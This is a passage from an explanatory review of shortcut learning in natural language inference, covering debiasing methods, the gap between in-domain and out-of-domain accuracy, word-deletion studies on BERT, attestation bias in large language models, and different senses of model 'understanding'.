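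In an invented example with β = 1, the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other labels 5% each. The main model still gives each label a probability of one third, so p′ is the same as *b*. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p′(correct label). If the correct label is contradiction, this factor is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If it is entailment, the factor is 0.95, so the main model learns much more from this counterexample.

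The method requires some idea of what the shortcut is. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) assumes that researchers can describe the bias beforehand, for example as word overlap. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* allows for several biased models at once. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) questions the assumption behind such methods that training should give less weight to every example a biased model gets right. A correctly labelled pair can contain a shortcut and still help a model learn inference.

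Wu and colleagues tried the method on both human-written and partly machine-written data. With the original SNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy on hard pairs from 80.3% to 82.9%, about as much as their filter did. With the filtered mixture of SNLI and generated pairs, accuracy reached 84.5%, so the gains from the method and the filter partly add up. On HANS, product-of-experts training gave 63.4% with the original MNLI and 68.8% with MNLI plus filtered generated pairs. These are single runs, and HANS scores vary by several points between runs. Wu and colleagues also found the method very sensitive to its settings and chose them separately for each evaluation set, which probably inflates the results.

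### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Successfully removing a shortcut can still make a model do worse on some examples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why with a simple linear model for a task with two labels. The linear model weights each cue, whether the real signal or a shortcut, by log(*q* / (1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of training examples in which the cue is right.

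In one of Alavi's examples, the real signal is right 80% of the time, which gives it a vote of 1.4. Three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time, with votes of 2.9, 2.0 and 0.4. Consider the cases where only the 88% shortcut points to the wrong label:

- With all the shortcuts in place, the total is 1.4 + 2.9 − 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.7, so the model is right.
- Without the 95% shortcut, the total is 1.4 − 2.0 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the model is wrong.

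The model relied on the 88% shortcut all along, but the 95% shortcut outweighed it. In NLI, a give-away word might hide the effect of word overlap in the same way. In this linear model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of examples, and once both the 95% and 88% shortcuts are removed, the model classifies every group correctly.

Alavi confirmed with image classifiers that removing one shortcut can expose another. Training on edited photographs removed a shortcut based on the background, but accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. The evidence for NLI is weaker. Training on MNLI with 12 kinds of automatic rewriting raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%, while methods that selected some of the rewrites reached 62.3% to 62.8%. These results favour covering many shortcuts at once, but overall HANS accuracy can't show whether fixing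 one shortcut exposed another.

With only the 60% shortcut left, the linear model still classifies every group correctly if fewer than a third of the edits change the correct label. If the 88% shortcut is also left, the model misclassifies at least one group even when the edits are perfect. These limits don't carry over directly to a large network, but they are a reason to check edits by hand as well as with language-model judges.

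### Changing the input at test time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, address shortcuts at test time, without changing the data or the trained model. An editor produces one version of the input for each value of a known shortcut, such as one biography with a man's name and pronouns and another with a woman's. The final prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions for all the versions.

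To see why this helps, suppose 95% of the paralegals in the training data are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. Under the researchers' assumptions, changing the gender shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. If the rest of a biography suggests a 60% probability of attorney, the model gives about 97% for the male version and 7% for the female one. The plain average of the two is 52%. Averaging pulls the probabilities towards 50% but still ranks biographies by how strongly the text other than gender suggests attorney.

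Matton and colleagues tested this method on six language models fine-tuned on data with a shortcut that strong. On test data that reversed the link between gender and occupation, the method raised the AUC from 0.27 to 0.93, compared with 0.94 for models trained on balanced data. These models had been trained to predict both the text and the label. On a second task, judging solutions to maths problems that came with a user's opinion, the AUC rose from 0.06 to 0.73.

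Neither task is NLI, and in NLI the method would work better for some shortcuts than for others. An editor can change a person's gender in both sentences without changing the correct label, and might reduce word overlap by paraphrasing, but it can't remove "not" from most hypotheses without changing the correct label.

### Human-written or machine-written data

In most of these experiments, the shortcuts came from people, and machine-written text served only to repair them.

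| Repair | NLI training data | Tests of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (Wu and colleagues) | SNLI or MNLI, GPT-2's pairs, and mixtures | Hard pairs, HANS and others |
| Product of experts (Wu and colleagues) | SNLI or MNLI, alone and with GPT-2's filtered pairs | Hard pairs, HANS |
| Counterfactual premises (Román Jaimes) | SNLI plus GPT-5-mini's edits | Edits from the same process |
| Contrast set (Lin) | SNLI plus Gemini's edits | More of Gemini's edits |
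| Contrast set (Petrov) | SNLI plus rule-generated edits | Edits from the same rules |
| Automatic rewrites (Alavi) | MNLI plus rewrites | HANS |
| Edits at test time (Matton and colleagues) | None | None for NLI |

Only Wu and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from pairs that a generator had written, and their generator was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the crowd workers' data. Pairs from a prompted model could be harder to repair. A model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone far more often in GPT-4's data than in SNLI. Since the filter already rejects 77% of SNLI, the filter would probably leave very little of GPT-4's data. Product-of-experts training would have a similar problem, because a hypothesis-only model gets 96% of those pairs right, leaving the main model few pairs to learn much from. Counterfactual premises may work better for such data because they add pairs instead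 of discarding them.

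## What a high in-domain score shows about understanding

A high score on in-domain test pairs does not by itself show that a model understands inference. If the intended rule and a shortcut give the same label to every pair the collection process can produce, no test set from that process, however large, can show which of them the model follows.

In practice, the shortcut and the intended rule usually disagree on a few in-domain pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they agree on 95 of every 100 in-domain pairs and on none of the pairs in a challenge set. The table compares a model that always follows the shortcut with one that follows the intended rule but makes random errors on 5% of pairs.

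| Model | 100 in-domain pairs | 100 challenge pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the shortcut | 95 right | 0 right |
| Follows the intended rule, with random slips | 95 right | 95 right |

The in-domain test does contain some evidence here, in the five pairs where the rules disagree. The shortcut model gets all five wrong, while the other model probably gets at least four right. But the two models have the same total score, and nobody can pick out those five pairs without already suspecting that shortcut.

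Learning theory has the same limit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, start from a standard guarantee for a rule that fits all *n* training examples. If it takes *k* bits to describe the rule, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(k ln 2 + ln 20) / n

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 393,000 examples, about the size of MNLI's training set, has an error rate of at most 0.18%. For a 100-bit shortcut that fits the same examples, the guarantee is tighter, at most 0.02%. Yang and colleagues point out that two rules can both have such guarantees and still give different answers on other data. A learner that selects the simplest rule that fits will select the shortcut whenever it is shorter to describe.

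A model with a near-perfect in-domain score can still do much worse on other topics. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular dataset of real and fake news in which the real articles all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other publishers. A small BERT-like model reached an F1 score of 99.9% on held-out articles, but only 68.9% on articles about other topics from the same dataset, even after Verma adjusted for the different share of fake articles. The model had probably learned to recognise topics and house styles.

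### Good scores on damaged sentences

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts without having to name them in advance. They deleted every word of one class, such as nouns, from MNLI's premises and hypotheses. They reasoned that if BERT still scored well on what was left, it must be using clues other than meaning. The table shows BERT's percent accuracy, which was 83.7% with intact data.

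| Words deleted | From training pairs only | From test pairs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.7 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Verbs | 81.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Adverbs | 80.2 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| All except nouns and verbs | 71.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |

Some of the damaged pairs are gibberish. BERT correctly chose entailment for one whose hypothesis was "The of saving." Other pairs keep more of their meaning. For the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a", BERT chose contradiction, as a person might.

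Models given only the intact hypothesis score between 54% and 62% on MNLI, so give-aways in the hypothesis could account for much of the 69.8% that BERT scored without nouns. The results for damaged training data are weaker evidence, because BERT had already learned a lot about nouns in pre-training and fine-tuning may only need to teach it what the three labels mean. Talman and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training, which consisted largely of filling in missing words, may have helped. When they added damaged copies to the intact training set, accuracy on intact test pairs rose slightly, to 84.1%.

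Deleting adverbs hurt BERT's performance nearly as much as deleting nouns, although MNLI has 4.5 times as many nouns. This may be because part-of-speech taggers usually count "not" as an adverb. But "not" both hints at the label and changes what a sentence means, and the experiment doesn't show which BERT was using.

Accuracy fell further on Adversarial NLI. Without nouns in the test pairs, RoBERTa dropped from 73.8% to 43.7% on round 1 and to about chance on rounds 2 and 3. Talman and colleagues take this as a sign that Adversarial NLI has fewer artefacts than MNLI. The inference is weak, because a RoBERTa trained on intact hypotheses alone scores 42.8% on round 3, while the full model scores 32.4% on that round's pairs without nouns. Deleting the nouns probably removed clues to the label along with the meaning, so a large fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model had relied on meaning.

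The same team repeated the experiment on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI, and reported that accuracy stayed high on most GLUE tasks (*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022).

### When out-of-domain accuracy follows in-domain accuracy

An earlier study used intact sentences and changed the dataset instead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both and tested them on data from another collection. Accuracy was 24.9 points lower on average. These are the results for the models trained on SNLI:

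| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |

None of the six models did better on SICK than always guessing the most common label. This is partly because SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than SNLI does, so even a model that had learned SNLI's definition perfectly would lose points.

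The MNLI column supports the best reply to the argument from indistinguishability. The models that do better on SNLI also do better on MNLI, so what they learned from SNLI was useful beyond it. The argument shows that a high in-domain score could come from a shortcut that fails elsewhere, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared in-domain accuracy with accuracy on shifted test sets for more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plotted the two accuracies against each other, stretching both axes so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. For many pairs of test sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Across 1,060 models trained on the image set CIFAR-10, in-domain accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy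 on a newer version of the same test. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the same line.

Models are usually much less accurate on the shifted data than in-domain. But the loss is predictable from their in-domain accuracy, and the model that is most accurate in-domain is usually the most accurate on the shifted data too.

This gives a way to separate robustness from general quality. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines a model's effective robustness as its out-of-domain accuracy minus the accuracy expected from its in-domain score:

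ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. As a rough example, a line fitted to the log-odds of the first five models' accuracies in the SNLI table predicts that a model with BERT's 90.4% on SNLI would score about 68% on MNLI. BERT scored 75.5%, so its effective robustness is about 7 points. On SICK the same calculation gives roughly zero.

A positive value isn't enough to make a method useful. A model with 86.1% on SNLI and 60% on MNLI would be about 5 points above the line but far worse than BERT on both tests. The 2020 paper therefore also checks whether a method raises out-of-domain accuracy itself.

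Applying this to machine-written data raises two problems. The first is that SNLI and MNLI come from crowd workers who followed almost the same instructions, so a model could score higher on both by getting better at shortcuts they share. The second is that the result depends on the choice of in-domain test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the original measure "single-ID" because it uses only one. Among the largest T5 models that Hosseini and colleagues trained, the one trained on WANLI scored 60.0% on Adversarial NLI and the one trained on MNLI scored 55.4%. That 4.6-point lead looks impressive if the in-domain test is MNLI, where the WANLI model is 7.5 points behind, but small if the test is WANLI, where it is 21 points ahead.

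### Where the relation fails for NLI

NLI is one of the tasks on which out-of-domain accuracy does not rise linearly with in-domain accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes on MNLI, varying the number of examples, training steps and adjustable parameters. As accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on Adversarial NLI first fell and then rose. They suggest that models first learn an easier "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, and later learn to ignore it.

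How people collected Adversarial NLI may also explain the V. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that explains the straight line partly by weaker models seldom getting an example right when stronger ones get it wrong. Adversarial NLI consists of pairs that strong models got wrong, so this condition fails by design. The V is also shallow, because none of these models reached 40% on a test where guessing gets 33%.

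Teney and colleagues distinguish two ways in-domain accuracy can mislead. In underspecification, many rules score equally well in-domain but differ elsewhere. For example, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models scored nearly the same on MNLI but very differently on parts of HANS. In misspecification, the rule that scores best in-domain is not the best one elsewhere, so improving one score eventually lowers the other. Teney and colleagues found such trade-offs in images of tumour tissue, in four of five other datasets, and in another team's published results on three NLI benchmarks. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned commercial models on SNLI, the models' scores on harder test sets fell, which fits the same pattern.

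Misspecification matters in practice because researchers usually stop training, and choose between models, based on the highest in-domain accuracy. Where there is a trade-off between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, this discards the models that would have done best out of domain, so the trade-off never appears in the published results. Teney and colleagues reproduced this effect by plotting only the models that had trained for a fixed time. They concede that they can't say how common trade-offs are.

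*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with many irrelevant features can make the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy negative. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but unchecked synthetic data can contain both wrong labels and irrelevant features.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared NLI models with equal in-domain accuracy on SNLI or MNLI. Their out-of-domain tests included HANS and a set of medical pairs. Larger BERT models needed fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy but were no more robust on average. RoBERTa models pre-trained on more text were more robust.

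Better pre-training may also be why some later models avoid the lexical overlap heuristic. Gupta and colleagues report that a DeBERTa-v3 model trained on MNLI scored 98.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, so it must have classified at least 97% of the non-entailed pairs correctly, compared with 16% for the original BERT. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on SNLI scored 99.0%. Training on crowd-written data, which produced the shortcut in BERT, evidently didn't produce it in these models. DeBERTa beat BERT by only about 6 points on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the in-domain scores gave little idea of how different the two models were.

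### Whether large language models change the matter

A model that is only prompted can't learn shortcuts from fine-tuning, but it can still have learned them in pre-training. McKenna and colleagues describe two such shortcuts in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They tested the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and a third large model, and gave each model four solved examples with explanations.

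One shortcut is attestation bias, the tendency to accept a hypothesis because the training text supports it, whatever the premise. To measure it, researchers asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown, then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, the premise that George Bush was the governor of Texas entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas," but the new premise, that he resided in Texas, does not. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had judged the hypothesis true.

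The other shortcut depends on word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore do fairly well by predicting entailment when the premise's wording is rarer than the hypothesis's. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to predict entailment wrongly when the premise's wording was rarer. On pairs where relying on attestation gives the wrong answer, some of the models scored close to chance.

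Attestation bias is a serious fault in a tool that checks sources, since the tool may report that a document supports a claim just because the claim is true. The bias could also affect synthetic data. If a generator with this bias labels the pairs, it will label true hypotheses "entailment" too often, and a model trained on those pairs could learn to predict entailment from the truth of the hypothesis. None of the studies of synthetic NLI data discussed so far checked for this.

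The bias doesn't prove that the models lack understanding, since people also find arguments more convincing when they believe the conclusion. The ratios are also out of date, because they describe models from 2023 or earlier. Testing a current model on a pair of questions like those in the experiment would take little effort.

Yuan and colleagues directly compared prompting with fine-tuning. The table shows percent accuracy for GPT-3.5 prompted without solved examples and for a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI.

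| Model | MNLI | Adversarial NLI | WANLI | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 89.4 | 36.2 | 63.3 | 37.1 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.7 | 48.4 | 52.2 | 37.4 |

GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower than T5 on MNLI but 12 points higher on Adversarial NLI, so judging it by MNLI would have been a mistake. However, T5 was clearly better on WANLI, whose pairs imitate MNLI's. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of these test sets in pre-training.

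Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models do NLI by powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. His evidence is that they match human performance in-domain but decline quickly out-of-domain. He also rejects the view that the models merely repeat their training data.

His NLI evidence is too old to support a conclusion about language models in general. It consists of the two BERT studies by Talman and others described above, and a 2024 study of pairs from computer science papers that covers BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Mistral. The 2024 study also doesn't fit his argument well. RoBERTa had an F1 score of 77.2, compared with 79.8 for non-experts and 89.3 for experts, and its score fell by only about 2 points when it was moved to another branch of computer science. The near-perfect HANS scores of DeBERTa and T5 are also hard to reconcile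 with a quick decline out-of-domain.

Newer models score higher on hard NLI tests than the models Lappin discusses. In Stacey and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 77% on six difficult test sets before any fine-tuning, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. High scores count against the claim that models fail outside their training domain, but not against Lappin's claim about how the models get their results, because a better pattern recogniser would also score higher.

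### Three meanings of "understanding"

Much of this dispute comes from using "understanding" in three different senses. In the weakest sense, a model understands inference if it labels in-domain pairs correctly. An ordinary held-out test is the right evidence for this, provided its labels are sound and none of its pairs are in the training set. Understanding in this sense may be all a user needs if the texts to be checked come from the same source as the training data, because a shortcut that works on those texts does no harm until the texts change.

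A stronger sense of understanding requires the model to behave correctly when the data change. Evidence for this must come from collections with different writers and instructions, and from challenge sets on which a known shortcut fails, with separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs. A good result shows robustness only to the changes tested, so a claim of robustness should name them. BERT is reasonably robust to a move from MNLI to SNLI, where it lost 3.6 points, but not at all robust to swapping subject and object. A bad result also needs careful interpretation, because the new dataset may define the labels differently, as SICK does for contradiction.

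In the strongest sense, a model understands only if it gets the right answer for the right internal reason. Lappin's conclusion is about understanding in this sense, but most of his evidence on NLI is about behaviour. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model understands in this sense, because a model that does and one that doesn't could give the same answers on any finite set of challenge tests, just as they could on an in-domain test.

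Evidence about why a model gives its answers has to come from inside the model, and the 100 BERT models provide some. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of these models that used syntax to solve HANS's lexical-overlap pairs and another that treated sentences more like unordered bags of words. It cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who recovered almost the same two groups from the models' weights. Within a group, one model's weights can be changed gradually into another's without the loss rising much, but there is a barrier of higher loss between the groups.

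That shows an internal difference between models that MNLI scores don't distinguish, but not that the better group reasons correctly. A more direct test would change a model's internal representation of who paid whom without changing the words, then check whether the predicted label changes as it should. Correct reasoning also need not work the way human reasoning does. Lappin describes experiments in which language models track grammatical agreement through nested clauses better than people do, apparently because they don't share the limits of human memory.
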